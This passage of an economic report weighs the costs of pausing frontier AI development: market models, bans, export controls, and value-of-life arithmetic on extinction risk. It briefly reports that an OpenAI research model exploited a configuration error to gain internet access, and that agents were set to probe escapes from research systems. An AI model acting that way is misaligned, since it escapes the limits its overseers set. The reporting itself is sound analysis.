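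A pause could still set off a collapse. Investors who financed data centres in the hope of more capable AI might refuse to lend more, and companies might postpone AI projects until they knew what would be legal. A hardware cap could also stop companies from building data centres for existing models. Brown lists tighter financing and restrictions on data centres as risks to investment.

### One investor's model of a pause

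The most detailed estimate of how a pause would affect share prices is a May 2026 post by Bayesian Investor, who wanted to protect a portfolio heavily invested in chipmakers and to predict how much political opposition a pause would face. Nobody has peer-reviewed the model, and its author calls some of the assumptions fairly arbitrary.

In the scenario, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their previous speed. When the pause ends in 2030, moderate regulation allows about half the progress companies would otherwise have made. The S&P 500 falls by 27.8 percent when the pause begins.

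| Companies | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | −56% | −50% |
| Large cloud and technology companies | $22 trillion | −34% | −24% |
| Frontier laboratories | $3 trillion | −69% | −64% |
| Companies selling AI applications | $4 trillion | −44% | −34% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | −12% | −1% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −28% | −18% |

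The author expects investors to overreact at first, partly because those who bought shares with borrowed money would have to sell. Shares in companies outside AI would recover almost completely within a year, supported by lower interest rates than there would be without a pause.

The post tests six assumptions by changing them one at a time. The table shows the immediate change in the S&P 500.

| Assumption | Smallest fall | Central case | Largest fall |
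|---|---|---|---|
| AI's importance to economic growth (low, medium, high) | −22.5% | −27.8% | −31.8% |
| Dependence of AI's near-term value on new training runs (low, medium, high) | −22.2% | −27.8% | −31.2% |
| Annual growth in available compute (40%, 63% slowing to 40%, 80%) | −24.1% | −27.8% | −30.8% |
| Progress allowed after the pause (75%, 50%, 30% of normal) | −24.5% | −27.8% | −30.3% |
| Length of the pause (1, 2, 4 years) | −27.5% | −27.8% | −29.6% |
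| Easy tasks left for AI to take over (few, some, many) | −27.1% | −27.8% | −28.4% |

Setting the first two assumptions low together reduces the fall to 18.9 percent, and setting both high increases it to 35.9 percent.

Most of the damage in the post's model comes from the regulation after the pause, so the length of the pause hardly matters. AI companies lose $1.8 trillion of revenue during the two-year pause, but $543 trillion in total by 2040, before discounting (own arithmetic from the published figures). By 2040 their revenue is about five and a half years behind the path without a pause, and the gap is still widening. An investor who expected full-speed development to resume in 2030 should therefore expect a smaller fall in share prices, though the post doesn't estimate how much smaller.

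The most contestable assumption is that growth without a pause would climb to 30 percent a year by 2040. AI revenue alone would then reach $200 trillion, about six times today's US GDP. All six tests keep this assumption, so they make the result look more robust than it is. If investors in 2028 expected growth of 4 or 5 percent, as Moll and Imas do, they would lose much less from a pause.

Share prices in September 2026 gave little sign that investors expected explosive growth. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, traded at 16 times its expected profits for the next year, compared with an average of 33 over the previous four years, according to NDTV. But the model assumes that AI's progress will surprise investors in 2027, so prices from 2026 can't show whether it is right.

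The post also gives an implied loss of market value in the AI sector of $840 trillion, which is hard to take literally because it is almost 12 times the value of the whole S&P 500 in the model. The falls in share prices are much smaller because they depend on the author's judgment of how investors would adjust the price they pay for each dollar of profit, which is as much about market psychology as about AI.

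### Why lower share prices are not lost output

Share prices can fall without any drop in production. In Bayesian Investor's model, companies outside AI lose $4.2 trillion in market value at once and regain about $4 trillion of it within a year. Their factories and shops stay the same throughout, but investors change how much they will pay for future profits.

Some losses to shareholders would be gains to others. If a pause made computing power cheaper, cloud companies would earn less from each chip, and their customers would pay less. Software companies might be worth more if AI were slower to replace their products. Estimates of forgone output already include much of the remaining loss to shareholders.

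Falling share prices can reduce output in the short run, however, because people who feel poorer spend less. Goldman estimates that gains in AI shares added 0.25 percent to US GDP over the past year by raising consumer spending. Knightley assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth over three and a half years, and estimates the boost from the market's rise since ChatGPT's release at 0.44 percent of GDP. Economists more often treat such a figure as extra spending every year, which would make the effect more than three times as large.

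Under the annual version, Bayesian Investor's one-year loss of $12.7 trillion would cut spending by about $190 billion a year, or 0.6 percent of US GDP. If shares stayed at their initial low, $20 trillion down, and households cut spending by 2.6 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by 1.6 percent of GDP. Knightley cites the 2.6 cents from a Federal Reserve paper as the average up to 2020. Adding these losses to those from halving AI investment gives a total of roughly 0.9 to 2.7 percent of GDP (own arithmetic). An economy that normally grows by 2 percent a year would slow at the lower end of that range and shrink at the upper end.

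The wealth effect could be smaller, because foreigners own some of these shares, but it could also be larger. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) estimates that if household wealth did not grow after inflation in 2026, GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 between June and December would have been enough to cause that.

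Capital Economics and Bayesian Investor could therefore both be roughly right. Chip shares could halve while the economy kept growing, because the US imports so much of the equipment and the richest households, who own most of the shares, spend little of each extra dollar. But Brown says falling share prices could reduce consumer spending, and a fall as large as Bayesian Investor predicts might turn a slowdown into a recession.

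### How markets moved in September 2026

Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei called for slower development, offers limited evidence of how investors might react to a pause. The S&P 500 closed 0.5 percent lower, the Nasdaq 100 lost 0.8 percent, and a large fund of chipmakers' shares fell 5.3 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *S&P 500, Nasdaq, Dow Drop On Chipmaker Weakness, Treasury Yield Pressure*. South Korea's main index, which depends heavily on the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, fell 3.6 percent, according to Asianet Newsable's *Chip Stocks Slide After Anthropic Calls For AI Industry Slowdown*.

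Many other shares rose. Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026) reports that in early trading Meta and Alphabet were up about 2 percent, and the software companies ServiceNow, Adobe and Workday more than 3 percent. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) suggests that investors were starting to distinguish companies that sell AI equipment from those that could profit by buying less of it.

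This differs from Bayesian Investor's prediction that the large technology companies would lose a third of their value. A modest slowdown could raise their profits by letting them spend less on chips, while a two-year halt followed by regulation would also take away much of the revenue they hoped to earn from AI. Amodei had not proposed a halt, and investors had little reason to expect one. Trump and the Chinese government dismissed his proposal.

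If the whole 0.5 percent fall in the S&P 500 reflected a greater chance of the pause Bayesian Investor describes, that chance rose by about 2 percentage points. The same calculation for chipmakers gives about 9 points (own arithmetic). One change in the odds of that pause can't explain both falls. Investors seem to have expected lower spending on chips, with little effect on most other companies.

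Even that conclusion is uncertain, because so much else happened at the same time:

- Traders saw a roughly 90 percent chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates that week, after inflation had accelerated.
- Oil rose above $100 a barrel as Saudi Arabia shut down an important pipeline.
- Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, a decision that Mint's *US market crash* reports alongside the fall. Investors could have taken this as a sign that OpenAI would have less money for chips.
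- The chip index had already been falling from a peak in June.

Higher interest rates and oil prices affect most companies, so they don't easily explain why chip stocks fell about ten times as much as the S&P 500 while software stocks rose. The pattern is reasonable evidence that news about AI mattered, though it is harder to tell which news. When the heads of rival laboratories agree that AI is moving too fast, investors also learn that AI may be more powerful, and more dangerous, than they thought. That could raise expected profits at some companies while talk of a slowdown lowers them at others.

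By late September the chip index was 19 percent below its June peak, according to NDTV. The fall began almost three months before the calls for a slowdown, so it should not be blamed on them. Ten-year US government bond yields had also risen above 5 percent for the first time since 2007, which made borrowing for data centres more expensive.

### Finished data centres and signed contracts

A pause can't recover money already spent on building data centres, so the economy as a whole loses only the value of what their computers would have done. That loss may be small if the computers can serve customers with existing models instead of training new ones, but it could be large if they sit idle for two years, because AI chips become outdated quickly.

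Companies have also promised to pay for computing power they haven't used yet. NDTV reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have almost $2.4 trillion of commitments for leases, energy and similar costs, most of them related to AI. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

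These payments mostly move money from one company to another, so they add little to the economy's total loss unless they cause bankruptcies. But they make a pause much more expensive for the company that pays. Mikhailov argues that laboratories could earn more by selling existing models, assuming they would save the billions they spend on training. A laboratory that had already committed to buying computing power would save much less. It would also have a strong reason to keep training, since using chips it had to pay for anyway would cost almost nothing extra.

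Lenders would rather see a borrower slow down than go bankrupt, and companies can renegotiate contracts or resell computing power. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that investors have bet on speed and so won't let companies slow down. Still, a laboratory with large fixed bills has good reason to lobby against a pause, or to ask for public money if one goes ahead.

The bills also make the timing of a pause important. With several years' notice, companies could sign shorter contracts and design new data centres to serve customers rather than train models. If governments acted suddenly after an accident, as in Bayesian Investor's scenario, companies would have no time to prepare. Bayesian Investor expects "medium-sized political pressures" to weaken such a pause, but also strong pressure to keep it from voters worried about their jobs.

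## What have actual bans, export controls and company pauses cost?

No government has stopped frontier training by law, so nobody can check the estimates against a real pause. The nearest cases are smaller. Italy blocked ChatGPT for most of April 2023. The United States has restricted chip sales to China, and in June 2026 it forced one of Anthropic's models off the market for 19 days. OpenAI stopped its own frontier training for 11 days that September. The chip rules cost Nvidia billions of dollars in sales, but researchers have had trouble finding any loss among people who lost access to a particular model. These cases are evidence of what a sudden disruption costs, but they are much weaker evidence of what a year without better models would cost.

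### Italy without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 because it saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, of Monash University, used the sudden ban to measure how much programmers depended on the chatbot. They tracked public activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared the change in Italy with the change in nearby countries over the same days. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all the countries equally.

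*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) followed more than 8,000 programmers in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italian output fell by about 50 percent for two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Output here means only the chance that a programmer released a new version of a piece of software on a given day, which averaged 2.4 percent and fell by 1.2 percentage points. The drop occurred only among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, and broader measures of their output did not change significantly.

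Italians also searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, which hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the ban had probably hurt the programmers because they spent time getting round it, rather than because they lacked ChatGPT.

Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). They studied over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and looked at four working days on each side of the ban. This time they found no significant effect on overall output. Their best estimate is that a programmer's chance of doing productive work on GitHub on a given day rose by about 3 percent, with a margin of error from a 4 percent fall to a 9 percent rise (own arithmetic).

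The effects differed by experience. Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to be active during the first two business days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced users produced about as much as before but closed fewer issues (bug reports and other tasks). One explanation is that ChatGPT had been misleading beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it got 52 percent of 517 programming questions wrong and people missed the errors 39 percent of the time, but they can't rule out that it was simply a distraction. Their measure of experience is crude, since it depends only on whether someone opened a GitHub account before 2017.

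The ban removed one product for a few weeks. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also runs on OpenAI's technology, stayed available, and programmers could keep using ChatGPT at home through a VPN, though many employers prohibit VPNs on their networks. The result is also poor evidence of what people would lose if a government banned the models of 2026, because the ChatGPT of that time got half its programming answers wrong.

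### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, because officials believed that users could get past the model's safety filters. Anthropic could not reliably tell who was foreign, so it switched off Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for everyone, according to AI Central's *Grounded*. Its other models kept running, and error messages directed programmers to one of them, Opus 4.8. Access began to return on 1 July, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

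*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the suspension of Fable 5 as a natural experiment. It compares Fable 5 users with developers who never used the model, before its release, while it was available, during the suspension and after access returned. It measures the share of their proposed code changes that project owners accepted. Opus 4.8, the best substitute, scored 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability. The study also covers eight upgrades to other Anthropic models between February and September 2026, and concludes overall that higher-scoring models did not get more work done.

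If that conclusion holds, programmers lose little in the short run by falling back one model. But these programmers had used Fable 5 for only three days, so they had barely begun to rely on it. The share of changes accepted also doesn't measure one of the main benefits of a stronger model, which is that people attempt harder work.

Anthropic's share-sale prospectus warns that government actions could reduce its revenue, but Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) gives no figure for what the June order cost. As a rough check, the company's total revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45 percent from the second quarter.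 These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second (own arithmetic). Revenue therefore more than doubled in the second quarter, which contained almost the whole suspension. Growth slowed afterwards, which thezvi attributes mainly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models and being impressed by OpenAI's new one.

Some of what Anthropic lost may have gone to its rivals. Within a day of the order, the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot each released a new model that users anywhere could download and keep. Zhipu said the ban proved that foreign customers can't rely on American AI. Zhipu's shares closed 33 percent higher the following Monday, according to AI Central's *Investor and Informant* (2026). Investors were reacting to its new model as well as to the ban, so the rise does not measure how much business moved to Chinese companies.

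### What export controls cost Nvidia

The United States has barred Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia responded by designing a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell there. On 9 April 2025, the government told the company that it would need a licence for the H20 too.

NVIDIA (2025) reported that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips that quarter before the export rule and was unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It also took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and materials it no longer had a use for. It had expected to write off $5.5 billion but reused about $1 billion of materials, according to Fortune (2025). It couldn't easily sell the finished chips elsewhere because customers outside China could buy better ones, and a steep discount might have taken sales from its other products.

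Nvidia then expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter, according to AllMind's *Nvidia expects to lose billions in revenue*. That would bring lost sales over the two quarters to $10.5 billion. Adding the $4.5 billion charge would count part of the loss twice, since it covers chips and materials Nvidia would have used to make those sales.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's total revenue |
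|---|---|
| April 2025 | $44.1 billion |
| July 2025 | $46.7 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion |

The export rule slowed NVIDIA's growth at first. Revenue grew by 6 percent in the quarter to July 2025, and would have grown by about 24 percent with the missing $8 billion (own arithmetic). In the next quarter, however, revenue was 62 percent higher than a year earlier, and NVIDIA (2025) said cloud companies had sold out of its chips. By October 2026 revenue had doubled again. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing to China.

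Nvidia might have grown even faster with Chinese customers, so this growth doesn't prove that the controls cost it little. If Nvidia could sell every chip it managed to produce, losing China mostly changed who bought them, but if it had spare capacity, it lost those sales. Its chips were sold out in late 2025, which suggests that supply was the limit, at least for that period. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, worried more about the long run. He argued that the controls would help Chinese chipmakers grow and shut American companies out of the market (Fortune, 2025). If he was right, most of the cost will come later, when those chipmakers compete with Nvidia in other countries.

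Even the size of Nvidia's remaining Chinese business is uncertain. Sales billed to China fell from $3.7 billion to $2.8 billion in a year, but a billing address is weak evidence of where chips end up. Nvidia billed $10.1 billion to Singapore in the same quarter, and said nearly all the restricted data-centre products in that total were for American customers.

Nvidia's figures also don't measure what China lost. A Chinese company that can't buy an H20 loses the difference between what it could have done with that chip and what it can do with the next best one. That difference could be much larger or much smaller than the chip's price. Chinese models were still competitive in June 2026. AI Central reports that Zhipu's new model matched or beat Opus 4.8 on at least one benchmark, though it also claims that leading Chinese laboratories had relied heavily on Claude's answers to train their models.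 If so, copying made up for part of the missing computing power, and the controls might have cost China more without it.

### OpenAI's 11-day pause

The restrictions on ChatGPT, Fable 5 and the H20 took away products that customers were already using or buying. In September 2026, OpenAI instead paused training of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and the company's internal use of its frontier models resumed on 1 October.

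During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents try to break out of its research systems, then fixed the weaknesses they found. One was a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Neither report of OpenAI's statement gives a cost for the pause.

OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so it spent about $20.9 billion. Eleven days of that spending comes to $2.5 billion (own arithmetic), which is an upper limit on the amount wasted. The true waste must have been far smaller, because much of the money went on serving customers, which continued, and the security work was useful.

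The pause could also have delayed later revenue. OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). If revenue rises steadily to that total, and the pause set all of the growth back by 11 days, OpenAI would lose roughly $3 billion by the end of 2027 (own arithmetic). Both assumptions are generous, because OpenAI may miss its forecast and could make up some of the lost time.

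OpenAI's later sales don't settle whether the pause reduced its revenue. Third-quarter revenue was about 50 percent higher than in the second quarter, but then it stalled. At the end of November OpenAI was earning at a rate of $50 billion a year, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal forecast. People familiar with the matter mostly blamed the disappointing launch of a new model, GPT-6.2, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). They did not blame the pause, though nobody outside the company can rule out that lost training time made the model worse.

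The stall counts against Mikhailov's argument that laboratories could do better by selling the models they already have. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September and stopped growing when the next model disappointed, so its revenue seems to depend a good deal on new releases. But customers were choosing between OpenAI and competitors that were also improving. If every laboratory paused, none could take customers by releasing something better, and each would probably lose less than if it stopped alone. Anthropic seems to see its position this way. According to thezvi, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

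### From a company's loss to a country's

The table compares these losses with company revenue and with US GDP of about $30 trillion. The losses for OpenAI and Anthropic are deliberately extreme upper limits. OpenAI's is everything the company spent during the pause, as if all of it were wasted. Anthropic's is 19 days of revenue from all its models. All the percentages and both upper limits are this report's own calculations.

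| Loss | Amount | Share of the company's revenue in the quarters affected | Share of a year's US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, lost H20 sales over two quarters | $10.5 billion | 12% | 0.035% |
| OpenAI, 11-day pause (upper limit) | $2.5 billion | 25% | 0.008% |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 suspension (upper limit) | $2.4 billion | 21% | 0.008% |

Even these shares of GDP overstate the cost, because revenue includes what a company buys from others, much of it imported. A lost sale also frees resources, since the factories that would have made H20s can make other chips and the customer keeps the money. The clearest waste in the table's first row is the material Nvidia had to write off.

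A long pause could cost far more than a few hundredths of a percent of GDP. The lowest estimate for a one-year delay based on mainstream forecasts is $0.4 trillion, almost 40 times Nvidia's lost sales, and these cases don't contradict it. Programmers who lost Fable 5 could switch to a model that was nearly as good, and they knew better ones were coming. A frontier pause would let them keep their existing models, so its first few weeks might be even less disruptive than the Fable 5 suspension. But the suspension's 19 days were too short to measure the loss that would build up later in a pause.

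Nvidia's recovery also depended on other customers. In the quarter to October 2026, the largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, and smaller clouds and other businesses bought $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). A chipmaker can sell to other countries when one stops buying, but if every country halted frontier training at once, Nvidia's sales would depend on how much more computing its customers wanted for existing models.

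## Does a pause still have a net cost once catastrophe and lives are counted?

The cost estimates so far leave out any harm that a pause would prevent. A pause leaves people better off overall if the reduction in catastrophe risk is worth more than the growth and medical progress it delays. At the value US regulators put on a life, a one-year delay to all of AI's benefits breaks even if it lowers the chance of human extinction by between 0.05 and 2.7 percentage points (this report's arithmetic, explained below). The threshold depends on how fast AI would make the economy grow, but often more on whether AI would help people live longer.

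### How much risk would growth justify?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones calculates the highest probability of extinction that people should accept in return for much faster growth. In the model, society can either use AI, which raises growth in consumption per person from 2 to 10 percent a year but may kill everyone at the start, or never use it.

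The result depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. The number η measured this in the earlier calculations of explosive growth (Jones calls it γ). When η is 2, his formula for wellbeing is:

```
u(c) = 7 − 1/c
```

c is consumption relative to today's, so wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Jones chose the 7 so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, or about $250,000 for an average American. Infinite wealth would raise wellbeing by only a sixth, and ordinary growth would eventually produce much of that gain anyway. When η is 1, wellbeing has no ceiling, and people should accept far larger risks. The table gives the highest acceptable risk of extinction.

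| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column assumes that AI also cures enough disease to cut the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent. When η is 2, this raises the acceptable risk about sixfold, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones (2025) explains in a set of slides that only a person's total risk of dying matters, whether from cancer or from AI.

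Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. In a simpler version of the model, people choose how many years to run AI. If η is 1 and each year carries a 1 percent risk of extinction, they should run it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but create a one-in-three chance that everyone dies. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead, they should not run it at all.

Neither version measures the cost of a pause, because both compare using AI with going without it permanently. Someone who would accept a 29 percent risk rather than never use AI might still wait a year to lower the risk to 27 percent. Jones notes that delay may be the best choice while the risk can still be lowered.

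### What is a life worth?

The value of a statistical life, about $10 million for US regulators, reflects what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That can be more than a year's income because a person who died would lose decades of life.

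Lowering extinction risk by one percentage point is therefore worth $34 trillion for about 340 million Americans. Mainstream forecasts put the cost of a one-year delay at $0.4 trillion to $11 trillion, so a delay would break even if it lowered the risk by between 0.01 and 0.3 percentage points (own arithmetic). Those estimates stop at 2030 and leave out the health benefits of AI, so they understate the cost of a delay.

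*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) uses the same value of life to estimate how much a country should spend on AI safety. Jones compares the risk to Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. His baseline assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction over ten years. It also assumes that spending could remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He concludes that the country should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

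When Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. He recommends spending at least 1 percent of GDP, which is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026).

The model's spending figures look much too high, even by Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but the resulting cut in risk, a third of a percentage point, is worth only about $33,000 (own arithmetic). The model seems to measure spending in units of a decade's income and the value of life in units of a single year's. In Jones's baseline, even the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety. If the risk were 5 percent, that dollar would buy about two dollars' worth. Large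 spending could therefore be justified, but only if the risk were larger or safety work more effective than he assumes. The $100,000 figure doesn't depend on the model.

### Why one model rejects almost any risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion than Jones. They argue that even if AI could do all valuable work better than people, growth would explode only if people also handed over their decisions to AI, because human managers and officials would otherwise slow growth. Getting most of the gain therefore means risking a permanent loss of control.

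The comparison is between a world growing at 1.75 percent a year and one growing at 5 to 40 percent. If AI brings 30 percent growth and people discount future wellbeing by 3 percent a year, a planner with η at 1 should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 percent. The same planner would accept certain extinction 42 years later. With η at 2, the highest acceptable risk falls to about one in 100,000.

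That figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's, mostly because Growiec and Prettner place a much higher value on life. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as they need to survive. In their formula for η = 2, this makes a year of life worth about 47,000 years of consumption, compared with six years in Jones's paper. If their planner used Jones's value, the acceptable risk would be about 8 percent (own arithmetic), close to Jones's result.

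With η = 1, a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption, so the results are less extreme. Even then, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. But this figure applies to people who already have safe AI and 30 percent growth, and who could soon live well on an eighth of their income, so it doesn't show that people would give up that share of their income today.

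### The case against delay

Opponents of a pause count lives too. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could halve that number, each year of delay would result in about 30 million preventable deaths. These are people who exist today, including cancer patients who would die a year before a cure arrived. Some opponents add that a government that forbids life-saving research not only fails to help but also stops others from helping.

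Delay also prolongs poverty. An extra dollar matters far more to a family that can't afford medicine than to an average American, which averages hide. In Jones's model with η at 2, someone who consumes half the US average values a year of life at two and a half years of consumption, compared with six for the average American (own arithmetic). For 10 percent growth, that person should accept an annual extinction risk of up to 4 percent, compared with 1.7 percent for the average American. A rich country that paused AI for everyone would therefore impose its lower risk tolerance on poorer people, who have more to gain from growth.

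Finally, small gains in growth compound. Raising growth from 2 to 2.5 percent a year makes an economy 28 percent richer after 50 years.

The argument from compounding is the weakest of these because it treats the extra growth as permanently lost. An economy that gets the faster growth one year late is only about 0.5 percent poorer after 50 years. The argument about poverty is stronger, though it assumes that poor people would receive much of the gain. The argument about lives is the strongest, but a small reduction in risk would be enough to offset it. Thirty million is about 0.4 percent of the 8 billion people who would die in an extinction, so on a simple count of lives, a year's delay breaks even if it cuts the risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points.

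### Bostrom's short, late pause

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the fullest case that delay would lead to deaths. Bostrom, a philosopher, compares developing AI far more capable than people to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Everyone alive today will eventually die, so forgoing such AI isn't safe either. He counts only the interests of people who already exist.

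In Bostrom's simplest model, which compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, a launch would raise life expectancy even if the chance of catastrophe were as high as 97 percent. If people have 40 years left on average and AI could reduce the annual chance of death to one in 1,400, survivors of the launch could expect to live another 1,400 years, and a 3 percent chance of that is worth about 40 years. Bostrom says the 97 percent figure shows only when life expectancy would rise, not that such a risk is acceptable. His fuller models allow for safety progress, the discounting of future years and the possibility that each extra year of life is worth less than the last. Accepting high risks is still often the best choice in these models. Giving more weight to the worst-off people further shortens the best wait before launch.

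For many settings, he recommends moving quickly until the technology exists, then pausing briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in the abstract, which is quoted on Marginal Revolution. A pause at that stage makes sense if researchers learn the most about safety once they can test the actual system. It should be short if they solve the easiest problems first.

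Counting lives gives a rough rule for how long a pause should last. If every survivor would gain an equally long life, a pause should continue as long as each extra year cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points, the share of people who die in a year (own arithmetic). A pause that cut the risk by 5 percentage points in its first year and 0.5 points in its second should therefore end after the first. Very large benefits from AI don't change this rule much, because they increase what is lost both when people die during the wait and when a launch fails.

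Critics objected that Bostrom barely considers how likely medicine is to extend lives without superintelligence. He accepts that such progress could justify a much longer wait. If ageing-related death rates were about to fall by 90 percent, for example, waiting 50 years might do less harm than waiting 10 years does now. Others objected that existing people care about more than their own lifespans, and want their children to live and the world to continue. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in present circumstances.

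Bostrom says he isn't giving an overall verdict. In the online version, he says he had also planned to examine the best timing for minimising existential risk, but left that out to keep the paper from getting even longer. The paper therefore works better as an estimate of what people alive today would lose from delay than as a recommendation to governments.

### How large a cut in risk would justify a year?

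Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, compares using AI with never using it, while Bostrom's fuller models look for the best time to launch. The following example uses Jones's approach to ask how much risk a one-year delay would have to remove. The results are this report's own calculations, and they rest on these assumptions:

- Only people alive today count. They have 40 years left on average, which means a 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, and they discount future wellbeing by 1 percent a year.
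- A year of life is worth six years of today's consumption. Together with the first assumption, this makes the rest of a person's life worth about 180 years of consumption, or $10 million at average US consumption of $56,000.
- Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. With AI, it grows permanently by 2.5 percent in the low forecast (the median that economists gave Karger and colleagues for total growth) or by 30 percent in the high one.
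- The delay postpones all of AI's benefits by exactly one year.
- If a catastrophe happens, it kills everyone as soon as AI arrives.

```
Break-even cut in risk = loss from the delay / value of the life that follows it
```

With η at 2 and no health benefits, the delay in the low forecast costs each person 0.08 years of consumption, or about $4,500. That is 0.05 percent of the value of the life that follows, about $9.9 million, so the delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of extinction by 0.05 percentage points, or one chance in 2,000. In the high forecast, the delay costs about $46,000 and the life that follows is worth $10.7 million.

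The table gives the necessary cuts in percentage points. The rows with health benefits assume that AI halves the annual death rate when it arrives.

| Assumptions | Low forecast | High forecast |
|---|---|---|
| η = 2, no health benefits | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| η = 2, half the death rate | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| η = 1, no health benefits | 0.08 | 2.0 |
| η = 1, half the death rate | 1.3 | 2.7 |

When η is 2, the growth forecast has little effect on the threshold. Moving from slightly faster growth to explosive growth raises it by less than half a percentage point, while halving the death rate raises it by more than one percentage point in both forecasts. A government could therefore reduce the cost of a pause by exempting medical research, or by letting companies use existing models for that research.

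Several of the assumptions overstate the cost of delay. A 2.5 percent annual chance of death gives the right life expectancy, but it also implies about three times as many deaths a year as occur. With Jones's rate of 1 percent, the thresholds in the two health rows fall to between 0.5 and 1.6 points. No medical breakthrough could halve the death rate immediately, because researchers would have to test new treatments and hospitals would have to adopt them. A frontier pause would also leave existing models in use, so a year without new models might delay the benefits by less than a year.

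Postponing a catastrophe by a year has some value even if the risk never falls, because everyone lives for that year first. If the chance of extinction is 5 percent, the postponement is worth about 0.3 years of consumption per person. In the low forecast without health benefits, this is more than the delay costs, so a one-year pause would be worthwhile even if researchers learned nothing during it.

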